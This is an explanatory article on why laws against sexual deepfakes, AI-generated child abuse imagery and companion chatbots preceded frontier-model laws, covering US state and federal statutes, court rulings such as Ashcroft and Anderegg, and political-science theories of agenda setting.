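# Child safety and the first laws on generative AI

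## What is regulated, and why some issues reach legislatures first

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from what it learned in training. Lawmakers have written binding rules on it since about 2019. Many of the earliest rules covered fake sexual images of real people and sexual images of children, and from 2025 others covered chatbots that minors use. Laws about the most capable AI models, and the catastrophes some researchers fear they could cause, came later and in far fewer places.

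The gap between laws on faked intimate images and laws on frontier models, the most capable general AI models, is easiest to see in the United States. Virginia extended its law against spreading nude images of another person to cover faked ones, effective 1 July 2019. California's governor signed the state's first law on frontier models in September 2025. New York's gap is shorter. Its amendment on intimate images took effect in November 2023, and its frontier-model law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect in January 2027.

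The law school of Washington University in St. Louis keeps a list of American AI laws by effective date. Going by titles alone, roughly forty of the state entries, from about thirty states, concern intimate images, sexually explicit media or sexual images of children. One entry, the RAISE Act, concerns frontier models. The list omits California's frontier law and the deepfake laws that California and Texas passed in 2019, but a few omissions can't account for such a large difference. The three federal entries are two executive orders and one statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which concerns intimate images.

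About twenty states on the same list also have laws on AI in election material, most of them in effect since 2024 or 2025, so sexual images were not the only early subject of legislation. The European Union started with a general AI law in 2024 rather than laws on particular uses, and that law put duties on the providers of general-purpose models from August 2025.

### The terms

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, video or recording of a real person. The term also covers non-sexual fakes, such as a faked speech by a candidate. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images, including deepfakes, made or shared without the subject's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the usual term for sexual images of children, whether made with a camera or with software.

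These categories overlap. Suppose a boy runs a photograph of a fifteen-year-old classmate through a nudification tool, an app or model that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The result is a deepfake and NCII, and if it is explicit enough it is CSAM as well. What separates the last two in law is consent. An NCII case turns on whether the subject agreed. For CSAM agreement is irrelevant, and in many countries mere possession is a crime, so a legislature that adds AI images to its CSAM law brings in heavier penalties with very little new text. (Images of children who do not exist are harder, at least in the United States, where the Supreme Court has given some of them free-speech protection.)

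A companion chatbot is one that people use, or that a company designs, for ongoing emotional or social conversation. A general assistant can therefore become a companion when a lonely teenager treats it as one. The worry is about weeks of conversation rather than a single picture, and the obvious party to regulate is the company that runs the service.

Laws often define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Frontier-model laws place duties on developers because of severe or catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Much of the political difficulty arises because these laws are meant to act before the harm occurs.

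### Which law came first

The answer depends on which laws count as binding generative-AI laws. Here, a law counts if it has enforceable duties or penalties and if its text or legislative record shows that it covers AI output. This definition excludes voluntary commitments, strategies and study commissions, but includes some laws that never mention artificial intelligence. Virginia's amendment, for example, covers a "falsely created" image, whatever tool produced it.

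Under this definition, Virginia has a good but disputed claim to be first. California's Bot Act took effect on the same day, according to the WashU Law list. That Act covers automated accounts that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. It applies to simple scripts with canned replies as well as to language models, so it fits the definition only on a broad reading.

A test based only on a law's wording would include much older laws. British law has covered "pseudo-photographs" of children since 1994, and the term fits AI output well enough. But the lawmakers of 1994 had photo editing in mind, so their statute is better understood as one of the earlier laws that later legislatures borrowed from.

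The answer changes again if we count only laws that place duties on the companies providing the AI. China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for software that generates or alters media, took effect in January 2023 and bound all providers of such services. The claim that sexual deepfakes were regulated first therefore holds fairly well for laws that punish users, but looks wrong for laws that bind AI providers.

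Which of two laws came first can depend on whether we compare the dates they were signed or the dates they took effect. The president signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, four months before California's frontier law. But California's law took effect in January 2026, before the federal duty on platforms to remove images began on 19 May. The years below are years of passage for laws and of introduction for bills.

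| Case | Jurisdiction | Year | Who carries the duty | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State deepfake laws | US states, Virginia among the first | 2019 onward | People who make or share the images | Criminal penalties, civil suits |
| Sexual deepfake law | South Korea | 2020, widened 2024 | Makers and distributors; since 2024 also those who possess or view | Criminal penalties |
| Take It Down Act | US federal | 2025 | People who publish NCII; online platforms | Criminal penalties; removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
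| Companion-chatbot laws | New York, California, then other states | 2025 onward | Chatbot operators | Reminders that the chatbot is not human; protocols for users at risk of suicide |
| Offence on abuse-image tools | United Kingdom | Bill of 2025 | People who make, possess or supply the tools | Criminal penalties |
| General AI rules | China; European Union | 2022–2023; 2024 | Providers of AI services and models | Labelling and content control (China); labelling, documentation and risk management (EU) |
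| Frontier-model bills | California, Utah, Illinois | 2024 onward | Developers of frontier models | Safety plans, incident reports |
| Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law | US federal | 2025 onward | State governments | Lawsuits and funding pressure against state AI laws; bills in Congress to displace them |

### Explanations from political science

Political scientists have long asked why governments act on some problems and leave others alone, and one line of work starts with how problems are described. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them prominent, in a way that favours one view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. It illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease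 that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent chose the same option when it was described as leaving 400 to die.

A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl easily fits all four parts of a frame. The problem is a humiliating picture, and the cause is whoever made it, along with the site that left it up. The moral judgment is obvious. The remedy is to punish the maker and require the site to remove the picture. Frontier risk fit much less well in 2019 and for some years after, because experts disagreed about what the problem was, and the cause might be a model that nobody had yet built.

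Entman also stressed omission, because audiences rarely supply a cause or cure that the text leaves out. In the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, elites and the press did not discuss negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. If framing explains the order of AI laws, then the remedies in the statutes should match the campaigners' account of the harm. If that account leaves out the training data, or the decision to release a model for anyone to download, the law should leave it out too. A law that regulated how models are built or released after a campaign about bad users would count against the theory. Phrase counts from committee hearings should be read with caution because, as Entman noted, finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced the audience.

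John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* emphasizes timing. *Current Trends in Multiple Streams Research*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarizes his view of policymaking as three separate streams of problems, policy proposals and politics. Occasionally a policy window opens, and someone can briefly join the three streams.

On this view, passing a law takes both a scandal and a draft that is ready. Bills on sexual deepfakes were easier to draft because many states already had laws against "revenge porn", all of them had laws against CSAM, and a clause on synthetic images takes a page. The sponsor of a frontier-model bill has to invent most of the definitions and then defend them. If this view is right, laws should pass soon after a publicised incident, with wording that is older than the incident, and a sponsor who misses the moment should have to wait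 for another. The dates are easy to check, but almost any year has some incident to point to afterwards, so a fair test has to include the incidents after which nothing passed.

In *Social Construction of Target Populations*, Schneider and Ingram (1993) focus on who a law helps and who it burdens. They sort these groups by political power and public image. Advantaged groups, such as business and scientists, have power and a good image. Contenders, such as the rich and big unions, have power and a bad image. Dependents, such as children and mothers, have a good image but little power. Deviants, such as criminals, have little power and a bad image. Elected officials gain by rewarding the advantaged and punishing deviants, so, according to the theory, they do more of both than solving the problem requires.

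Schneider and Ingram argued that officials want to appear on the side of dependents such as children but have little reason to spend money on them. Policy for children therefore tends to be symbolic, and often falls to lower levels of government or the private sector. Burdens on business meet fierce opposition, and officials try self-regulation before anything harsher.

For AI, the theory predicts early and heavy criminal penalties for individual makers, little money for victims or investigators, and action by states before Congress. It also predicts mild duties for AI developers that rely on their own reporting. That prediction treats large technology companies as advantaged businesses, but they may by now be contenders. For contenders, the theory predicts complex, vague statutes whose burdens look severe in public and do little in practice. Because the two categories lead to different predictions,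 anyone testing the theory has to choose between them before looking at the laws.

That difficulty is close to an old objection. In *Social Construction (Continued)*, Lieberman called the theory's treatment of policy and social construction circular. Ingram and Schneider answered that their purpose was to understand how images of groups shape policy, which then affects how citizens see themselves and take part. Their reply doesn't quite remove the problem, because if the only evidence that a group has a bad image is that the law punishes it, the theory cannot be proved wrong. The 1993 article offers a way out, which is to measure these images separately, from speeches, press coverage and surveys. It also concedes that nobody had yet studied how officials actually see the groups.

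Young people may not fit a single category either. *Social Constructions of Children and Youth* applies all four to them. When the maker of a deepfake is a classmate of the victim, one child is cast as dependent and the other as deviant, and the theory does not clearly predict which view lawmakers will act on.

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) restates the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones had published in the early 1990s. The theory holds that policy in most areas barely changes for years and then shifts abruptly. It attributes this pattern to governments' limited attention, which leads them to leave most issues to small communities of specialists. Where one interest dominates such a community, it has a "policy monopoly", which rests on a simple and favourable public image. Civilian nuclear power was such a monopoly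 while people associated it with progress and expertise. The monopoly began to collapse once opponents had led people to associate nuclear power with danger.

When the image of an issue changes, new participants get involved and small events can have large effects. American federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings had all risen together. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot identify which of the three was the primary cause, because all were part of the same feedback process. They also note that advocates can choose their venue, so those who fail in Congress can try the states, and vice versa.

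The theory predicts a trickle of laws followed by a burst, with states acting while Congress is stuck. The timing in the WashU Law list roughly fits, since only four of the forty or so sexual-imagery entries took effect before 2023. But convincing image generators reached the general public in 2022, and a rise in the number of victims would alone produce the same curve. Venue also fits deepfake laws and frontier-model laws about equally well, since states led on both, so it doesn't explain why one kind came before the other.

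### Moral panic and threatened children

The sociology of moral panics comes closer to judging whether the alarm is justified than these accounts, which require no view on the question. Cohen (1972) made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups of the 1960s. In an introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen discussed five elements that commentators had since drawn from the idea: concern, hostility towards those blamed, wide consensus, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility (the panic comes and goes suddenly). Cohen was explicit that calling something a moral panic does not mean that nothing happened.

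Two British murders in 1993 show what turns a crime into a moral panic. After two ten-year-olds killed the toddler James Bulger, the trial judge remarked that violent films might be part of the explanation. The press speculated that the boys had watched *Child's Play 3*, and Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies. A police inspector later said that checks of the family homes and rental records had found no such film. The racist murder of the teenager Stephen Lawrence never became a full panic. The blame fell on the police, who had the power to defend themselves. In Cohen's account, a successful panic needs a soft target, a victim the public identifies with, and a belief that the problem extends through the wider society.

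If a panic produced the early AI laws, we would expect them to target easy opponents such as anonymous app makers and leave large companies alone, and we would expect legislators to lose interest as quickly as they gained it. American states have now been passing such laws for seven years, which may count against the panic theory. It is harder to judge whether the reaction was disproportionate, because that requires an agreed measure of the harm.

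Best (1990), in *Threatened Children*, studied a closer precedent, the American campaign over missing children in the early 1980s. Campaigners used a broad definition of a missing child, horrifying cases and very large estimates. In Best's account, earlier reformers had worried about rebellious, deprived and sick children as well as child victims, while the newer campaigns focused on children menaced by deviant adults. Best concluded that a society mobilised in this way may still be unprepared to protect children from ignorance, poverty and ill health.

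If Best's pattern holds, we would expect laws against harms that have a villain and few laws against harms that don't, such as a chatbot's slow effect on a child's schooling or friendships. Companion-chatbot laws fit this pattern poorly, because the threat they address is an ordinary commercial product.

### The rival explanation: victims came first

Some harms may have got early laws mostly because they were the first to produce identifiable victims. By 2019, strangers had put real women's likenesses into pornography. A woman who had been targeted could go to the police, learn that the law did not cover a fake, and tell a legislator about it. Nobody could bring a similar complaint about a frontier model, because the models of 2019 were weak and a law against a future catastrophe protects no one in particular.

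If that is right, laws in each place should follow the first publicised victims there. Child victims should get no priority over adults, and other harms with named victims should get laws about as early. The election laws fit this explanation, since candidates are easy to identify, often vote on the bill themselves, and are not children. Fraud fits less well. People who lose money to a cloned voice are also identifiable, yet only one title on the WashU Law list concerns financial abuse with AI-generated media, a Texas law in effect since September 2025. Ordinary fraud statutes already cover such scams, however, so legislators may have seen no gap in the law. The explanation should probably require both a named victim and a gap in existing law that the victim's case exposes.

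The amended explanation is hard to distinguish from its rivals, because campaigners also need a named victim to frame an issue, and a named victim also opens a policy window. The most useful comparisons are between harms whose victims are equally visible and equally unprotected but differ in public standing, such as a schoolgirl and an adult performer in pornography. China and the European Union pose a separate problem for the explanation, because both wrote general rules for AI providers without waiting for a frontier model to injure a particular person.

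## Child online safety law before generative AI

When Virginia amended its law on nude images in 2019, American legislators had spent more than twenty years writing child-safety rules for the internet. Laws against the sexual abuse of real children survived, as did a law on collecting children's data. But until 2025, courts struck down most laws that limited what adults could read or publish.

### The first internet laws

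The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to knowingly send "obscene or indecent" messages to a minor online, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Publishers had a defence if they used certain kinds of age check. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the Act violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

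Justice Clarence Thomas later described the case in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a Supreme Court decision on a Texas age-check law. The defence gave publishers little protection in 1997, because many could not keep minors out without also keeping adults out. The ban also reached far beyond pornography, to material with serious educational value. The ban on obscene messages, however, covered speech that the First Amendment does not protect. Under a test from 1973, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

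*Reno* left another part of the Act, Section 230, in place. It became the most durable part of this child-protection law and the technology industry's main legal protection. In 1995 a New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, because it presented itself as a family service that screened out unsuitable content. The ruling made it legally safer for a service to screen nothing. Section 230 removed that incentive by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post, and by protecting services that remove offensive material in good faith.

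Congress tried again in 1998, passing two statutes with similar names. The Child Online Protection Act (COPA) made it a crime for commercial websites to post material "harmful to minors" without an age check. It used the obscenity test, adjusted for minors, so it was much narrower than the 1996 ban. COPA never took effect because a court blocked it. The Supreme Court left the block in place in 2004 because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would protect children less well than a criminal law.

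The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is still in force. It requires a website to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the site is aimed at children or the operator knows the child's age. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law, and in 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle a COPPA case and a similar claim by New York. Because COPPA regulates a business practice, it avoided most of the legal problems that defeated COPA. Its weakness is the knowledge requirement, because general-audience platforms could set a minimum age of 13, ask for a date of birth and accept the answer without checking it. This is one reason later bills emphasized age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age.

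### The 2018 exception to Section 230

Section 230 never protected platforms from federal criminal law, so a company that knowingly hosted CSAM could face federal charges. But the law did block most lawsuits by victims and most state prosecutions. The campaign to change this centred on Backpage, a classified-advertising site where traffickers had sold minors for sex. Victims had sued the site and lost because of Section 230.

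The resulting statute, usually called FOSTA-SESTA after the House and Senate bills it combined, passed the House by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2 in early 2018. It opened platforms to state prosecutions and to some civil suits over sex trafficking. It also made it a federal crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Prosecutors had little need for the new offence created by FOSTA-SESTA. The Justice Department seized Backpage under older laws five days before the president signed the bill, and in 2021 Congress's auditors found that prosecutors had used the offence in only one case. The law affected legal services sooner. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, citing the risk of liability, and sex workers complained that they had lost safer ways to find and screen clients. Critics of later child-safety bills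 often cited FOSTA-SESTA as evidence that platforms respond to vague liability by removing lawful material.

The exception was also narrower than some supporters had hoped. In February 2026 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a conservative anti-pornography organisation, asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling in favour of Twitter. Two young men had sued the company over sexual images that a trafficker had obtained from them when they were minors. The appeals court held that Section 230 protected Twitter even from the claim that it had knowingly possessed and distributed the images, but allowed a claim about slow reporting to proceed.

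### Three bills that stalled

Between 2020 and 2024 senators tried to go further, and three bills dominated the debate. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the first, the EARN IT Act, in March 2020. Under the original bill, a national commission would have written best practices against child exploitation, and platforms would have had to follow them to "earn" their Section 230 protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill to make the practices voluntary and instead expose platforms to state charges and civil suits over child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The committee approved the bill unanimously in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it.

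The main obstacle to the bill was end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Companies can't find CSAM in messages they can't read, and opponents feared courts would treat the choice to encrypt as recklessness. Blumenthal refused to exclude encryption entirely as evidence, arguing that companies might use such an exemption as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". About sixty privacy and human rights groups wrote against the bill in 2022.

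Opponents also argued that the bill could weaken criminal evidence. Companies that scan for CSAM do so voluntarily, so the constitutional limits on government searches don't apply to them. If a law in effect forced them to scan, defendants could argue that the company had acted as an agent of the state and had searched without a warrant. The bill was meant to increase convictions, but it might have prevented some in this way. The sponsors replied that the best practices were voluntary, but that was only persuasive if a company could ignore them without losing lawsuits.

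The STOP CSAM Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would have let victims sue platforms and app stores for knowingly or recklessly hosting CSAM or assisting in certain crimes against children. It would also have required platforms to remove CSAM after a complete notification. The Judiciary Committee advanced it in May 2023. Durbin then added protections for encrypted services, but in February 2024 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who co-wrote Section 230, blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, blamed the technology companies for the delay, while Durbin blamed a lack of consensus among Senate Democrats. The committee advanced a new version in June 2025.

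The Kids Online Safety Act went furthest. Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn introduced it in 2022, after a former Facebook employee had disclosed internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. It would have given platforms a "duty of care", meaning that they had to take reasonable steps in designing their products to limit harms to minors such as eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and sexual exploitation. In July 2024 the Senate passed it by 91 to 3, together with an update of COPPA. A House committee approved a changed version in September, but Speaker Mike Johnson, citing free-speech concerns, did not bring it to a vote, and it died at the end of the year. (By 2026 it had returned as a bargaining item in the dispute over federal preemption.)

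People on both the left and the right objected to the duty of care. Civil-liberties and LGBTQ groups feared that officials would use it against material on gender identity, and some conservatives feared that it would suppress conservative views, such as those on abortion. Amendments addressed some of these complaints, but any duty that depends on which content harms teenagers still requires someone to decide what counts as harmful.

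The failure of these three bills suggests that protecting children is not enough to get a bill passed. All three had sympathetic victims, sponsors from both parties and lopsided votes in their favour. Schneider and Ingram expect burdens on business to meet fierce resistance, and this explains part of the record, since trade groups such as NetChoice fought hard. It can't be the whole explanation, because X supported STOP CSAM, several large companies endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, and much of the most effective opposition came from civil-liberties groups with little to gain commercially.

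One modest bill, the REPORT Act of 2024, did pass in those years. It widened the list of crimes against children that platforms must report and made them keep the evidence for a year instead of ninety days. It built on an existing duty and did not require platforms to judge lawful speech.

### Images with no real child in them

The courts' treatment of computer-made images goes back to *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), a case about ordinary pornography. Police had found obscene films in a man's house. The Supreme Court held that a state may regulate obscenity but may not punish someone merely for possessing it at home.

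In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court treated sexual images of children as a separate category that a state could ban even if the material was not obscene. The defendant had sold two films of young boys to an undercover officer. The Court's main reasons were that such a film is a permanent record of the abuse, that each new copy adds to the harm to the child, and that sales create a financial motive to abuse more children. It added that such images have very little value as expression. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court applied the same concern for victims to possession at home, so *Stanley* does not protect a collector of CSAM that depicts real children.

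This reasoning assumes a real child. By the mid-1990s, image-editing software had made that assumption less reliable. In the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A separate clause covered "morphed" images, made by altering an innocent picture of an identifiable child.

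In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" clause. The government could not rely on obscenity law to defend the clause, because it did not require an image to be obscene. The government also could not rely on *Ferber*, because making a purely virtual image abuses nobody. FIRE's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a case summary by a free-speech group, notes that the clause also covered adult actors who looked young, which put some mainstream films at risk.

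The government offered four further arguments, and the Court rejected each of them:

- Abusers could show virtual images to children to seduce them. The Court answered that the government cannot ban material for adults because it might reach a child.
- The images could encourage paedophiles to commit abuse. The Court found only a remote connection between the images and any later crime.
- A ban would help to dry up the market for real CSAM. The Court thought the opposite more likely, since few producers would risk prison for abusing children if artificial images sold equally well.
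- Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a real image was real. The Court replied that the government cannot suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

Technology has strengthened the last argument the most. Thomas agreed with the result in 2002, but wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in a narrow ban if such images ever made prosecution impossible.

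Congress responded within a year with the PROTECT Act of 2003. Its main measure was a new offence covering obscene visual depictions "of any kind", including drawings, that show a minor in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the minor exists. The obscenity requirement limited the offence to virtual images that the First Amendment does not protect. The Act also replaced the phrase "appears to be" with a clause on computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, but gave most defendants a defence if they could prove that no real child was involved.

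The 2003 obscenity offence predates text-to-image models but covers their output without amendment. It was harder to decide whether *Stanley* still protected someone who kept such images at home.

That question reached an appeals court in the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-made CSAM. The user had told the minor that he made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can run on a personal computer. According to the government, Anderegg had installed it on a laptop and set it up to produce sexually explicit images of minors. The Independent reported that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them CSAM. Prosecutors charged Anderegg under the 2003 offence with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and under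 another law with transferring obscene material to a minor. They conceded that the charged images showed no actual child.

The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana agreed. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge John Lee (2026) wrote that the court had to follow *Stanley* and *Ashcroft*, and that only the Supreme Court could change them.

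The full opinion, in law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), shows that the government offered little new material. It argued that the computer and software had crossed state lines, but the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. It also argued that *Stanley* concerned only adult pornography, but that decision was based on the privacy of the home. Its other arguments had already failed in 2002. *Ashcroft* had left open the possibility of a stronger showing that virtual images lead to abuse, but the government did not attempt one, and the judges' own reading of the research was inconclusive.

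Because the appeal concerned only possession, a person in those three states may keep an obscene AI image at home even though making it there may still be a crime. Sending it to anyone else remains a crime. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, on the legal site Counsel Stack, another appeals court upheld a conviction over obscene anime images in 2025. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because Seaton was guilty of receiving the images, not merely keeping them.

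| Image | Making or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse of a real child | Crime | Crime |
| Innocent picture of a real child, altered to show sexual conduct | Crime under federal law; the Supreme Court has not ruled on the clause | Same |
| Obscene image with no real child | Crime | Crime in the 2003 statute, but protected under *Anderegg* |
| Non-obscene image with no real child | Protected under *Ashcroft* | Protected under *Ashcroft* |

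Two of the three appeals judges added that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. Clay Calvert also argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) that the Court needs to clarify the law. The normal ninety-day period for asking the Court to hear the case ended on 23 November 2026, though the government can get an extension. No petition was publicly known by early December.

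### How *Paxton* changed the rules on age checks

*Reno* and the COPA ruling had left legislators few ways to restrict online material that is lawful for adults but not for children. Courts applied "strict scrutiny" to such restrictions, a test that few laws pass. Under it, the government must show that it has a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive method would achieve it. Parental filtering software was nearly always available as a less restrictive method, so online age checks looked hard to defend.

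Texas passed an age-verification law in 2023 with a single opposing vote in its legislature. The law requires commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors to verify that visitors are adults, using government identification or transaction records. Violators face penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if a minor gains access. By the time the Supreme Court ruled on a challenge to the law, at least 21 other states had similar laws.

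A trial court blocked the Texas law under strict scrutiny. An appeals court allowed it under the most lenient test, which requires only that a law be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the law needs to pass only "intermediate scrutiny", a test between those two. It must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Thomas reasoned that a state may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults is therefore incidental. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state no longer has to prove that filters would work less well.

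Thomas said the earlier cases were different because the laws in them had effectively banned the material for adults too. That reading is generous, because both the 1996 Act and COPA offered age checks as a defence. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have kept strict scrutiny and thought Texas might have satisfied it.

The *Paxton* decision covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest. In *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow*, Calvert (2025) stressed that the Texas law concerned sites with a large share of sexual material, and warned against applying the ruling to a dispute over Mississippi's age checks for social media. Minors have a right to receive most of the speech that teenagers read on social media or in conversations with a chatbot. The ruling therefore gives states much more support for requiring age checks on sexual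 chatbots than on general assistants.

### What AI legislation inherited

Federal law already covered altered pictures of identifiable children and obscene pictures of imaginary ones, and a state writing a bill on AI-made sexual images could copy either clause. But CSAM laws did not protect adults, and a fake nude of a teenager could fall outside the federal definition because nudity alone is not "sexually explicit conduct".

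The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) dates from 1984 and grew out of the missing-children campaign that Best studied. The Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2001) order allowed it to file a brief in the dispute over virtual images. It later endorsed EARN IT and STOP CSAM, and in March 2024 one of its vice presidents testified at a House hearing on deepfakes.

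NCMEC also runs the CyberTipline, which has taken reports of suspected child exploitation since 1998. Federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM once they know of it, but not to search for it. AI images could be reported through this system without any new legislation, and the Anderegg investigation began with such a report. These images also added to the system's workload, because investigators may spend time looking for a child who does not exist. In their separate opinion, in law.co's text of the case, the two judges noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. They were concerned that if developers or users want real abuse images to train models on, artificial images may increase demand for real ones, contrary to what the Court assumed in 2002.

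Money for investigators was harder to get. In response to EARN IT, Wyden and Representative Anna Eshoo proposed a bill to give the Justice Department $5 billion to pursue child exploitation, but Congress did not pass it. Schneider and Ingram would expect this outcome for a group that, like children, has a good image and little power.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and NetChoice had spent years opposing online safety laws, arguing that duties to remove content invite false complaints, that liability threatens encryption and that age checks burden adults. Those arguments apply directly to laws that put duties on platforms, but much less to a law that punishes someone for faking a sexual picture of a real child. After the ACLU's victory in 2002, its *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* noted that none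 of the groups opposing the 1996 Act had challenged its ban on altered images of identifiable children.

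## American state deepfake laws, 2019–2025

Virginia's House Bill 2678 of 2019 made one substantive change to an existing state statute. Marcus Simon, a Democratic delegate, introduced the bill on 14 January and the governor signed it on 18 March, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2678* (2019).

Virginia's older statute, from 2014, made it a crime to maliciously spread or sell a nude image of another person "with the intent to coerce, harass, or intimidate", when the offender knew or had reason to know that he had no permission. It already covered images "created by any means whatsoever", but it was less clear about whom a fake depicts. If a picture put one woman's face on another woman's naked body, a defendant could argue that the nude person was somebody else. The enacted text, the Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019), removes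 that argument by widening "another person" to include anyone whose image was used to make or alter the picture, if the maker meant to depict a real person and that person is recognisable.

Thubron, in *Virginia updates law to make deepfake revenge porn illegal*, noted that the law now covers simple Photoshop edits as well as deepfakes. (Thubron also quoted the phrase "falsely created", which often appears in accounts of the law but not in the enacted text.)

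The amendment kept the intent requirement, which narrows the crime considerably. Making a fake nude and keeping it private is not an offence under this section. Someone who posts one for money or amusement can argue that they lacked the required intent, a defence that a vengeful ex-partner does not have. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $2,500 fine, and the section exempts internet companies from liability for what their users post. The burden therefore falls entirely on individual offenders, as Schneider and Ingram's theory predicts.

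Simon's stated reasons were about adults. In Burke Connection's *Virginia General Assembly Expands Revenge Porn Law*, he called deepfakes a tool for harassing people "who are most often women" and pointed out that a harasser no longer needed a real nude photograph, only pictures of a face. The statute has no age limit, so it also protects schoolgirls, but neither its text nor Simon's quoted remarks mention children. Virginia did not amend its CSAM statute to deal with AI images until 2024. Virginia has the best claim to the first state law on sexual deepfakes, and it acted for adult women, which is some evidence that such a law could pass without child victims as the reason.

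### The other laws of 2019

Two of the four best-known deepfake laws of 2019 dealt with elections rather than sexual content. The legal publisher LexisNexis compared them in an early review. In June, Texas passed SB 751, which made it a crime to create or distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to injure a candidate or influence the result. In October, California passed AB 730, which barred deepfakes of politicians within 60 days of an election, and AB 602, which let victims of deepfake pornography sue for damages, legal fees and a court order against the person responsible.

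AB 602 has no criminal penalty. Liability depends on whether the person depicted consented, so a victim does not have to prove that anyone meant to harass her. But she has to find the maker and sue, which is little use if the maker is anonymous or has no money. Under Virginia's law, police and prosecutors do the work and bear the cost, but they have to prove motive.

*The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) examined 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and found that California, Texas and Virginia acted first. Laws on sexual deepfakes therefore had no real head start over laws on election deepfakes, even though the company Deeptrace estimated in September 2019 that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic. Laws on sexual deepfakes moved ahead later. LexisNexis found that most of the early criticism was aimed at the election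 laws, mainly on free-speech grounds. By the time of its review, two election bills in Illinois had failed, while Georgia had passed a law on faked sexual images.

Sexual-deepfake laws also had more existing law to build on. Forty-one states had laws against revenge porn when Virginia acted, and all fifty had them by June 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Nonconsensual pornography (revenge porn) laws in the United States*.

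### Why California's election laws fell

The courts blocked two newer, stricter California election laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September 2024. AB 2839 barred people from knowingly and maliciously spreading "materially deceptive" election content within 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after it. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such content. Newsom signed both after Christopher Kohls's parody video of Kamala Harris went viral, but the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) notes that legislators had introduced AB 2839 in February, long before the video. This fits the pattern Kingdon describes, in which a bill is drafted before the incident associated with it.

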